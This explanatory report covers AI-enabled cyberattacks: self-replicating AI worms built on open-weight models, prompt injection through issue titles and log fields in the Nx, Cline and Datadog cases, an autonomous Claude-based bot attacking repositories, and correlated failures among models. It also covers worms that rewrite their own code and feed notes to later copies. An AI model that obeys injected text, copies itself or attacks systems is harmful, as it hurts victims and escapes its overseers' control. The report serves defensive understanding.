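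An attacker can avoid paying to run an adaptive worm's model by using an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there, and the victim pays for the chip and the electricity. Captured machines without a suitable GPU, such as cameras, send their prompts to machines that have one.

Suppose that planning each attack takes $10 of computing and that the average victim is worth $2 to the attacker. With 10,000 victims, an attacker who rents the computing loses $80,000, while one who steals it makes $20,000. Households and small firms that were never worth a tailored attack could then become targets. Someone still has to build the worm, and a criminal could use the stolen chips for something else, such as mining cryptocurrency, but the attacker no longer has to spend money on each new victim.

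Attackers who run a model on stolen computing power also avoid the controls of a model provider. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, limit their number or close an account. SecureWorld's *Alert*, an article in the security trade press, contrasts Anthropic's Mythos, which the company or a US regulator can switch off, with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. An attacker who controls the machine running an open-weight model can also bypass any safeguards the model has.

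In the main experiment, however, the researchers answered the worm's queries from a shared pool of computing outside the network instead of stolen computing, because they had 30 GPUs and wanted to run all 15 trials at once. Each copy sent its queries back through its predecessors to the first machine, so unplugging that machine would presumably have stopped all the copies from planning further.

Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up both its model and a new copy of itself on another machine. They used five machines with real GPUs and gave the worm the administrator passwords in advance. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, and in 30 of 32 when it only had to start a copy. The parts work individually, but the experiment never combined them into an outbreak that ran on the infected machines' computing power.

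Hardware is another limit. The model needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and chips of this class cost tens of thousands of dollars. Millions are in use, but mostly in data centres, and many offices presumably have none.

### Could a worm use cheaper machines?

Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied whether a worm could do without such expensive chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they split a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. At that rate, a 100-word answer would take more than five minutes, and an attack that needs hundreds of answers would take a day or more.

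In a separate test, the researchers placed a worm on a simulated network of eight Android devices. With GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is much larger than the models that fit on cheap devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that these smaller models could do individual steps but could not manage the whole sequence, so they could not yet spread by themselves. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

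One result suggests that a worm could improve even if its model didn't. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software had launched the worm, its instructions were to spread, and the target devices required no password. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound and say "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's criticism seems right about breaking in, since a device with no password hardly tests that. It applies less to the finding that a model can install itself on an unfamiliar device, a separate task that smaller models often failed.

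### Was anyone defending the network?

The 33 machines in the Toronto experiment had no antivirus, no active firewall and no software to detect intruders. They kept ordinary logs, but there was no security team to act on them. The network was flat, so every machine could reach every other, and every machine had a security flaw.

The researchers also limited the worm. They gave it no means of hiding and did not tell it to cover its tracks, so it left obvious signs, such as unusual connections and the same passwords turning up on machine after machine. Nobody was looking for those signs, so the worm's lack of stealth did not hurt its results and does not offset the advantage it gained from the missing defences. How a stealthier worm would do against a defended network remains an open question.

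The share of machines with a usable flaw probably matters as much as the lack of defenders. The worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw, and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine as on the one it could break into, reaching the same number would take about 50 days. A better worm would give up sooner on machines it couldn't break into, but identifying them also takes work.

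*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) grades the evidence for various attacks involving AI agents. It separates laboratory worms like this one from evidence of uncontrolled spread on the public internet.

Guan and colleagues claim that the worm is a new class of threat. Cheek (2026), in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, calls it a confirmation rather than a breakthrough, which seems about right for the individual parts, since the worm used no zero-days and AI agents could already break into computers. The combination is new, though. Attackers used to choose between tailored attacks, which needed skilled people, and worms, which spread by themselves but only to machines with the right flaw. The experiment showed that one program can do both, at least under easy conditions, which means defenders can no longer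 expect one patch to end an outbreak.

### Much slower than Slammer

The fastest worm on record, Slammer (also called Sapphire), was far simpler. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited one flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The San Diego Supercomputer Center put the total infected at more than 75,000. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its spread alone disrupted banks, transport and government bodies. Paxson, Savage and colleagues wrote in a later article that it spread too fast for any human response.

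The adaptive worm spread from one machine to about 17 in five days, doubling roughly every 30 hours. Slammer's early doubling was over 12,000 times faster because it could send the same attack to every address without processing any reply, whereas the adaptive worm needed hundreds of model calls per target. Planning slows the attack but widens the range of machines it can infect. Slammer could infect only machines running one company's database software, while the adaptive worm took over Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices through dozens of different weaknesses.

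It is hard to predict how fast an adaptive worm would spread on a larger network. Guan and colleagues found that growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. At a steady three or so machines a day, the worm would take around 60 years to reach 75,000 machines. If it kept doubling every 30 hours instead, it would get there in about three weeks.

The gap between these figures depends on whether new copies add to the worm's ability to plan. In the main experiment they may have added little, because each run could send the models only about ten queries at a time, however many machines the worm held. A worm that captured GPUs as it spread would gain planning capacity and might accelerate, while one that mostly captured cameras and laptops would have more and more copies waiting for the same few chips. The small network probably also slowed the worm, which soon ran short of easy targets.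 Zhou and Freeman estimate that a worm on cheap devices would double every few days, but they did not observe this.

For now, an adaptive worm looks more likely to spread through one poorly maintained network than to repeat WannaCry. Many ordinary weaknesses are on machines that outsiders can't reach directly, and the elite exploits Halstead and Righetti describe remain the quickest way to hit very large numbers of machines. Faster chips and better models would narrow the difference in speed and reduce the number of faulty attacks, which caused most of the worm's failures.

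### Which ordinary measures still block it?

Patching one flaw everywhere would have stopped WannaCry but would barely slow an adaptive worm. Still, the headline of Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, is only half right, because the worm found no new flaws of its own. A machine with its patches installed, its default passwords changed and its services properly configured would have given it little to exploit. But these measures now have to be complete. Fixing two of a machine's three weaknesses stops a traditional worm that relied on either of them, but an adaptive worm can use the third. Removing unneeded software also helps, because it leaves less to secure.

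Dividing a network into sections limits the damage from weaknesses the owner has missed. If the 33 machines had been in three separate groups of 11, a worm starting in one group would have reached 11 at most. At the same 62% success rate, it would have copied itself to about seven machines instead of 20. Real companies need some connections between sections, so the protection is never this complete, but Guan and colleagues expect even basic division to limit the worm substantially. Requiring every machine and user to prove their identity for each request, even inside the network, would also make it harder to turn one break-in into several.

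Separation can matter even where each section looks safe by itself. In an invented example from Matsuoka, an attack would die out within either of two classes of AI agent alone. But each class can infect the other, so every infected agent leads to 1.09 more on average and the attack grows. Isolating the agents and removing whatever the attack leaves behind lowers the average to 0.38.

Monitoring should also work, at least against a worm like the Toronto one. It made conspicuous connections and reused passwords in ways that ordinary detection tools can look for, and a language model starting up on a company's GPU should stand out. A future worm could try to hide these signs, and could switch off security software on any machine it fully controlled. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code after failing, without being told to, and the researchers kept all their containment controls outside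 the machines it could reach. Companies would be wise to keep their alarms and logs out of a worm's reach too.

Defenders also have time to respond, which they did not have with Slammer. Five days to reach half a network is long enough for a person to notice an alert, disconnect the affected machines and change the stolen passwords. They would have to find every copy, though, because any that remained could break into the cleaned machines again.

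## How can one weakness reach many organisations through shared models and tools?

A worm has to find and attack each victim. An attacker who taints a file that thousands of organisations already download can skip that work, because the victims fetch it themselves. Organisations can also fail together without any tainted file if they all rely on AI models with the same weakness.

### What happens when an agent installs a package?

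Most programmers build on packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that other people publish on sites such as npm, the main package library for JavaScript. Packages often depend on other packages, forming a web of dependencies called the software supply chain. Many can also run commands on a computer as soon as somebody installs them. A firm that uses a package therefore trusts everyone who can publish a new version of it, or of anything it depends on.

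Coding agents now choose packages, install them and review changes that strangers propose. An agent's review is only useful if the agent sees the dangerous part, but when it installs a package, the package's code can run before the model has read any of it.

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for managing large software projects that has about 6 million installs a week. They exploited an ordinary flaw in one of Nx's automatic jobs, as Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack. The job ran on GitHub, where Nx keeps its code, whenever somebody proposed a change, and it would run commands written in the change's title. The attackers used this to steal the token (a password for programs) with which Nx published on npm. The malicious versions stayed up for four hours.

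The malicious versions collected passwords and tokens from each computer. They also looked for AI assistants made by Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and instructed any they found to list files that might contain secrets.

The assistants didn't help the attackers much. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz, found that about half of the victims had such an assistant. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default limits on which folders Gemini could open blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. The attackers rewrote their instruction twice, but one version led to refusals because it described the job as penetration testing, or authorised hacking. Overall, the assistants delivered files in under a quarter of cases. Those files contained fewer than 100 working secrets, out of more than 2,000 in the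 whole leak, so ordinary code stole nearly all of the secrets.

The leak exposed secrets belonging to over 1,700 users. Attackers then used stolen tokens to enter at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations, and made more than 6,700 private code repositories public. Wiz found thousands more working credentials in those repositories. Each break-in gave attackers credentials for the next, and they hardly needed AI. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) describes an earlier chain of attacks. In November 2024, an attacker stole a token from one project that gave access to a second, and four months later used the second to tamper with a third.

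### Assistants that read strangers' text

Attackers probably got into Cline, which makes a coding agent with over five million installs, through an AI assistant, whereas the Nx attack used AI tools only after the break-in. On 21 December 2025, the company set up the assistant to sort incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a project's GitHub page. Security researcher Adnan Khan soon noticed the danger, which he later described in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The title of each issue went straight into the assistant's instructions, and the assistant could run commands. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, the assistant obeyed instructions planted in an issue title every time.

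The assistant could not publish software, but its job shared a store of saved files with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the assistant's job could plant files in that store for the release job and steal its publishing tokens.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the assistant within 30 minutes. But according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), staff then deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the more widely used extensions for code editors were not affected.

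The only change was that the program also installed OpenClaw, the agent that AgentWorm infected in the laboratory. Cline calls this benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That seems to understate the risk, since a developer who doesn't know an agent is there is unlikely to secure it. How the thief got in is unproven. Khan saw signs of tampering in the release job between 31 January and 3 February and considers the assistant the most obvious route, but couldn't confirm it.

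Later in February, an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent running on a Claude model, began attacking well-known projects. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) lists some of the targets. Sharma (2026), who first reported the campaign, found that the account had run its own code on at least four of seven targets and stolen a token that could be used to change one of GitHub's most popular repositories. The account also tried to manipulate an AI code reviewer into adding malicious code.

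Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was one of the targets. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the company's own AI reviewer flagged the first malicious change 33 seconds after it arrived. By then an automatic job had already tried to run the attacker's command. That attempt failed, but a second succeeded about 20 minutes later through an ordinary flaw in how the job handled file names. The attacker made only a harmless file change on a separate branch, because Datadog's rules prevented automatic jobs from altering the main code. Two hours later, the attacker posted two issues with instructions for Datadog's Claude-based sorting assistant. Claude identified both as attacks and continued sorting.

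More than 10,000 public projects run automated jobs that connect to Claude through the same software. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.24% chance. One malicious issue sent to each of 10,000 projects would then hijack about 24 of them, assuming they all used that model and accepted text from strangers. But the attempts may well not be independent, because a text that works against the model in one project could work in thousands, while most texts fail everywhere.

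### Ten firms and one detector

Suppose ten firms each use a detector that misses 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same attack is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same detector, and it always gives the same answer to the same input, the chance is 5%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The middle row below assumes that 1% of attacks fool every detector, that the remaining misses are independent, and that each firm still misses 5% of attacks overall.

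| How the misses are related | All ten firms miss | At least one firm misses | Average number that miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40% | 0.5 |
| 1% of attacks fool everyone | 1% | 34% | 0.5 |
| One identical detector | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |

A small shared blind spot is enough to ruin the protection that ten detectors seem to offer. Diverse detectors with such a blind spot could be 99% independent and still all fail together about 100 billion times more often than multiplying their individual failure rates suggests.

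Sharing a detector does make it much less likely that at least one firm misses an attack. This helps if a single breach hurts everyone, for instance because one of the ten firms publishes a package that the other nine install. But when the shared detector misses an attack, nobody notices. With independent detectors, some firm almost always spots the attack and can warn the rest.

All these figures assume that attacks arrive at random, but attackers choose them. Someone with access to the shared detector could test attacks in private until one got through, then send it to all ten firms. If the firms used ten different detectors, the attacker would need a separate attack for each or one that beats them all.

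### How often do models make the same mistakes?

The largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes used exam questions rather than attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A firm that buys a second model from another supplier therefore gets a less independent second opinion than it might think, and this may get worse as models improve.

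Some of this agreement has little to do with the models, because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone and some answer keys are wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. Chance cannot explain that, because even if each model got half of all questions wrong at random, all 37 would almost never fail the same one. But the study traced some of the near-unanimous wrong answers to flaws in the test.

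In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much pairs of models agreed, correcting for tempting answers by checking how often other models chose them too. They tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum. They judged two models' similarity by how well a file-compression program could shrink their ordinary writing together, since shared patterns make text more compressible. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on the agreement scale, and the most different averaged 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers did not help predict agreement, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. Choosing a different enough second model might therefore remove about half of the excess agreement, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether such pairs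 make a combined system safer.

There is less evidence on security tasks. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested how well leading models and a specialised security model find vulnerabilities in code. The models all failed on some of the same samples, and all raised false alarms on some of the same harmless samples.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, come closest to answering the attacker's question of how many different attacks it takes to break most of a group of models. Their score is that number divided by the size of the group. If an attacker wants to break 17 models in a group of 20, the score is 1/20, or 0.05, when one attack breaks all 17, and 17/20, or 0.85, when each needs its own attack. A low score means the models share weaknesses, however strong or weak each one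 is by itself.

They then trained 20 varied image classifiers on the answers of a single teacher model. Afterwards, an attacker needed fewer distinct attacks to break 85% of the group, even though each classifier was about as easy to fool as before. Testing the classifiers one at a time would not have revealed the change. Groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also had lower scores than the groups they came from. Companies often use this technique, called distillation, because it is a cheap way to copy a stronger model's abilities. These tests assumed that the attacker could see inside the models, which is realistic for open-weight models but not for most commercial ones.

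### When the checker shares the writer's blind spots

Shared models can also put the same flaws into many firms' software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models. It found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. Newer models probably write safer code, but an attacker who learns which mistake a model tends to make can look for it in the code of every company that used the model.

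A second model might catch the mistake, if it doesn't share the habit. Let *b* be the chance that the writer leaves a flaw in a given task, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw escapes both is:

*average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t*

The covariance is positive when the writer and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose one task in ten is hard. On hard tasks, the writer leaves a flaw half the time and the checker misses half of those flaws, while neither fails on the other tasks. Each has an average failure rate of 5%, so multiplying the two rates would give one escaped flaw in 400 tasks. The actual rate is one in 40, because both fail only on the hard tasks.

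Ghanem argues that shared models undermine a common standard for independent checking, which requires the checker to be separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially. A checker and a developer can meet all three conditions and still use the same model. The argument is plausible, but Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether models fail together across writing, defending and attacking software.

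People's errors aren't independent either. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A second check may work better if it uses a different method, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. But a proof covers only the flaws it was designed to rule out, and it doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

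### Shared records and tools

Agents with different owners can also affect each other through records they all read. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents responding to a cyberattack. One raises alerts, another collects logs, a third makes repairs and a fourth approves risky steps, all using a shared record. An attacker adds a false note to the record saying that an infected computer has already been isolated. The agents then keep dismissing genuine alerts, even though every model and tool is working properly.

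If those agents belonged to four companies, the note could mislead all of them without anyone sending a message. It would also affect agents that joined later. A prompt-injection filter might well let the note through, because the note is a false statement rather than an instruction. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates how harm can arise even when every agent does its job.

Shared tools create a similar problem. Agents increasingly connect to outside software through common protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, which set the format for requests and results. Cline runs a marketplace, which it likens to an app store, for tools that use this protocol. A compromised tool there could reach agents at every firm that installed it, much as poisoned add-ons spread AgentWorm.

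Each firm can see only some of the effects of a shared weakness. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, point out that a person may approve one agent's simple-sounding request without seeing that it triggers payments or database changes by other agents. They scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems and found large gaps, especially on data leakage and unpredictable behaviour. However, they generated the threats with a language model and had one professional check the first round, so some of the gaps may concern threats that will never matter much.

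Reid and colleagues sort these situations by who has authority over the agents. A firm that runs every agent can shut any of them down. Firms that connect their agents on a joint platform have to agree on rules. On the open internet, there may be nobody in charge. A firm that finds a false note in a shared record can stop its own agents from reading it, but may have no way to delete it or warn everyone who relied on it.

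### Can one fix protect everyone?

Sharing can also speed up repairs, because a central fix can protect victims faster than warning them one by one. After the Nx attack, Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations directly, and most said they hadn't known they were affected. Almost 80% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then cancelled them centrally, and within about a day only 5% still worked.

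But the cancellation came three or four days after the attack, and it covered only GitHub's own tokens. More than 40% of the stolen npm tokens still worked when Wiz published its analysis.

A platform's owner may also hesitate to impose a fix. GitHub gave automatic jobs safer default permissions in February 2023, but only in new repositories, so Nx's repository still had the old ones. GitHub has warned since 2021 about the risky type of job that both Nx and the first project in the earlier chain used. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* criticises GitHub for still offering it without a safeguard. A stricter rule would presumably break many harmless jobs. Npm could have helped too. It let people install the malicious Nx releases even though they lacked the digital signature that genuine releases carried to show where they came from.

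Shared models offer the same opportunity. Hamsen and colleagues cite estimates that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds 40.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 21.7% against Opus 4.6. Only projects that switch to the newer model get that improvement, but they don't have to train anything.

Automatic updates deliver tainted versions as quickly as fixes. After finding the flaw at Cline, Khan advised users to turn automatic updates off. A firm that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided the tainted Nx and Cline releases, which were available for four and eight hours respectively, but it would also have installed every urgent patch a day late.

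Giving up shared models altogether could weaken each firm's own defences. If the ten firms replaced their shared detector, which misses 5% of attacks, with ten independent ones that each missed 10%, the chance of all ten missing an attack would fall from 5% to one in ten billion, but the average firm would miss twice as many attacks. It would usually be better to keep the best model and add a safeguard that doesn't depend on a model. At Datadog, the AI reviewer flagged the attack, but fixed limits on what automatic jobs could change contained it.

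## What happens when attacking AI meets defending AI?

When attackers and defenders both use AI, each side can exploit what the other does. A patch shows attackers where a flaw was, and defending agents have to read text that attackers wrote. Automatic defences can shut down healthy systems, sometimes because an attacker deliberately triggered the defences. Each side also adapts to the other, so test results go out of date.

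Attackers already use AI to turn patches into exploits, and they have tried to mislead AI defenders. Simple automatic defences have shut down healthy computers. A chain reaction among AI defenders, each responding to another's shutdowns, is still a hypothesis.

### A patch tells attackers where the flaw was

A developer fixes a flaw by changing the faulty code, and anyone can then compare the old version with the new one. Akamai's *Patch Wednesday* describes how researchers do this by hand. They guess which file contained the flaw, list the differences between its two versions, and pick out the change that matters for security. Microsoft releases most of its patches on one Tuesday a month, and security people call the next day "Exploit Wednesday". Defenders rush to do the same analysis as attackers, because understanding a flaw lets them detect or block attacks on it before they have installed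 the patch everywhere.

AI speeds up analysis for both attackers and defenders, but defenders can still end up exposed for longer. Suppose attackers need ten days to turn a patch into an exploit, and a firm needs five days to understand the patch and 25 more to test and install it. The firm is exposed for 20 days. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster for both, attackers need one day, but the firm still needs 25.5 because testing and installation take as long as before. Its exposure grows to 24.5 days. The firm's best option is to put a temporary block in place after its half-day analysis, but this works only if the block stops the exploit that attackers end up writing.

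An early experiment suggests how much published details of a vulnerability can help an attacker. According to sec.today's *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when it had the public description of each, and one (7%) when it didn't. The article objects that the agent could also see web search results, so it may have found exploits that other people had already written. This is a good reason not to call the agent a skilled hacker, but real attackers can search the web too.

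In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attacker who had automated the whole process, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Google's analysts had found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the program continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it, with no human involved. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used on real targets.

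It is less clear how much damage exploit_agent did. The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), and a comment in a configuration file described exploit_agent as a "pilot", so some or all of the data may have been stolen using older methods.

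Two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software show how quickly attackers and defenders can now move. Attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, researchers had generated working exploits with language models. Three days after that, a campaign that probably also used language models to build its exploits hit hundreds of organisations, Riley reports, and in one case the attackers went from a first foothold to control of the network's administrator account within minutes. Disclosure probably let many more attackers exploit the flaws than were already doing so.

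Google expects patched flaws to be a more efficient target for attackers than zero-days, because a patch narrows down the code a model has to study. That seems right for attackers who want many victims and don't care who they are. But attackers still exploit zero-days. Markovic reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

Defenders can feed the problem by finding flaws faster, because each flaw they find leads to a patch, and each patch is a clue to use against anyone who hasn't installed it. The average number of patches waiting for installation is:

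*patches arriving per month × months needed to install each one*

A firm that receives ten patches a month and takes a month to install each one has ten publicly known flaws open at any time. If AI doubles the number of patches, the firm has 20 open flaws unless it also halves its installation time. Vulnerability disclosures have already risen, nearly doubling between January and August 2026, according to Markovic's account of Google's September analysis. Finding flaws is still worthwhile, since attackers with similar tools would discover many of them anyway, but the benefit goes mainly to organisations that patch quickly.

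The same tools also produce many exploits that supposedly work but don't, and defenders now have to check them. Attackers' tools are easier to catch, at least for now, because they favour speed over stealth and leave traces.

### Defending agents have to read what attackers write

Large companies have a security operations centre, a team that watches their systems for signs of attack. Many of these teams now use language models to sort alerts, summarise incidents and recommend a response. The models work from logs, the records that computers keep of events, and attackers can write parts of them. When somebody fails to log in, for example, the log may record whatever they typed as a username. An attacker can type an instruction there for the defender's model to read.

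*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) argues that this kind of prompt injection differs from hiding instructions in a web page or document because the hostile text is part of the evidence the model has to analyse. An agent that books hotels can skip a suspicious website and use another, but a security agent can't skip suspicious log entries, because its job is to examine them.

The study tested GPT-4o mini on three tasks: classifying log entries, summarising them and recommending repairs. It compared an unprotected model with three defences, using 200 logs for each combination. One defence gave the prompt a clearer structure, another cleaned up the log fields before they reached the model, and the third restricted the form of the model's answer. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so its results would be weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed against current models, but the limits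 of the defences don't depend much on the model. A model that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" can't leak a password, but a wrong answer of "harmless" can still help an attacker. Cleaning up the logs may remove a planted instruction, but it can also remove evidence of the attack.

Attackers have begun to target defending AI outside the laboratory, but there is much less evidence that they succeed. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises a case from Google's September 2026 report, in which a group Google labels UNC6780 broke into developers' accounts and tampered with software packages. The group put hostile prompts into JavaScript code, apparently to interfere with AI security scanners. It is unclear whether the prompts worked on any scanner. In the attack on Datadog earlier in the year, the company's Claude-based assistant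 recognised both malicious issues it received.

The harm from hijacking a security agent would depend on the agent's powers. In *Why your SOC's new AI agent might be a malicious actor*, a TechRadar opinion piece, the chief executive of a security company warns that a compromised security agent could become an insider threat. The piece has no data, but the concern makes sense. A hijacked agent that only labels alerts can hide an attack, while one that can disable accounts and change firewall rules can carry one out. The main reason to give agents such powers is that attacks are getting faster, and a person who has to approve each step may be too slow.

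### Provoking a defence into doing the damage

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly identified an essential Windows file as a virus. The software removed or isolated the file on many computers running Windows XP, which then restarted repeatedly. There was no attacker, and the software handled the file as McAfee had designed it to handle a virus.

An attacker can also set off a defence deliberately. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock that colleague out. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, locked out many office workers by guessing passwords. Neither example needed AI. An AI defender might avoid some of these mistakes, because it can consider the context before it acts. But an attacker can try to persuade it to act, and it can do more than lock an account.

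False alarms are a problem even for a very accurate agent, because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent examines a million events a day, of which ten are real attacks. It catches all ten and mistakes only one in 10,000 harmless events for an attack. It will still interrupt about 100 harmless activities a day, so only about one response in 11 is correct. An attacker who can make harmless events look suspicious can push the number of interruptions much higher. The firm must then tolerate the interruptions or make the agent less sensitive, which may be what the attacker wanted.

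Shutdowns could also spread from one firm to another. If a payment company's agent cuts off a server, payments will fail at a shop that relies on it. The shop's agent might mistake this for an attack and shut down something that a third firm needs. As with a worm, the chain dies out if each shutdown causes fewer than one other on average. Otherwise it can keep growing until it runs out of systems or somebody stops it.

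Something similar happened on the US stock market on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. A mutual fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The Dow Jones share index fell by several hundred points within minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. The price of the contracts began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

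The comparison holds for how trouble could start. Each program followed a rule that made some sense on its own, but together they caused a collapse before people could work out what was happening. Deliberate provocation may also have played a part. US authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by misleading other traders. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, though economists disagree about how much his spoofing mattered that day.

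The comparison with trading programs holds less well for how the trouble would spread and end. Those programs all reacted to the same prices, whereas most companies' networks affect each other only where they share a supplier, a cloud service or a stream of security warnings. A chain reaction is therefore less likely, but it would be harder to stop. An exchange can pause buyers and sellers together, while a pause in automatic defences would leave attackers free to continue. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the day's most absurd trades, but nobody can undo the theft of a database or the hours a hospital spent without its records.

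Firms can limit the damage by capping how much an agent may shut down without human approval. The right cap depends on how fast the attack spreads. An agent limited to isolating five machines an hour could have kept pace with the adaptive worm in the Toronto experiment, which took over about three a day, but would have been far too slow to contain Slammer.

### Each side adapts to the other

A defence can get worse without changing. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks that use familiar tricks and 40% of attacks that use new ones. If one attack in ten uses a new trick, the detector catches 85% overall. Once attackers notice which tricks get through and use new ones in six attacks out of ten, it catches 60%, but the figure in the firm's test report from a month earlier is still 85%.

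Some of this adaptation has already happened. The attackers who tampered with Nx rewrote their instructions to victims' AI assistants twice, and the researchers who built AgentWorm rewrote it and got it past Hermes Agent's scanner. In both cases people did the rewriting. AI could make each round of rewriting cheaper and faster, for attackers and for the defenders who have to respond.

Researchers have started to test AI attackers directly against AI defenders. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (2026) tested whether planning by a language model made an attacker more effective in CAGE 4, a simulated company network with several sections and a team of defending programs. Neither side had a complete view, and the attacker had to explore the network, break in, gain more access and then do damage. The language model set the attacker's broad aim every 20 steps, and a second program,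 which learned by trial and error, chose the action at each step.

Only the attacker's second program trained during this experiment. The defender was an AI system from earlier research, chosen as a strong opponent. An experiment like this can show whether an attacker can learn to beat a particular defender, which is useful to know before buying that defender, but not what would happen if the defender also learned from its defeats.

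*RvB* (2026) comes closer to a contest in which both sides respond, because an attacking agent and a repairing agent take turns on the same software. The attacker, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, had up to 30 turns to explore and break into a web application. It then wrote a report with steps for repeating the attack. The repairer used the report and the application's source code to locate the flaw, write a patch and check that everything else still worked. If the first repair failed, it could retry up to three times.

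This is a sensible way for a firm to test its own software, but it makes defence look easier than it is in a real attack. A real defender gets no report from the attacker and would have to reconstruct the attack from its own logs, parts of which the attacker may have written to mislead it. The test also gave the attacker a fixed number of turns, while a real attacker can come back next month with a better model.

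### What happened when machines competed

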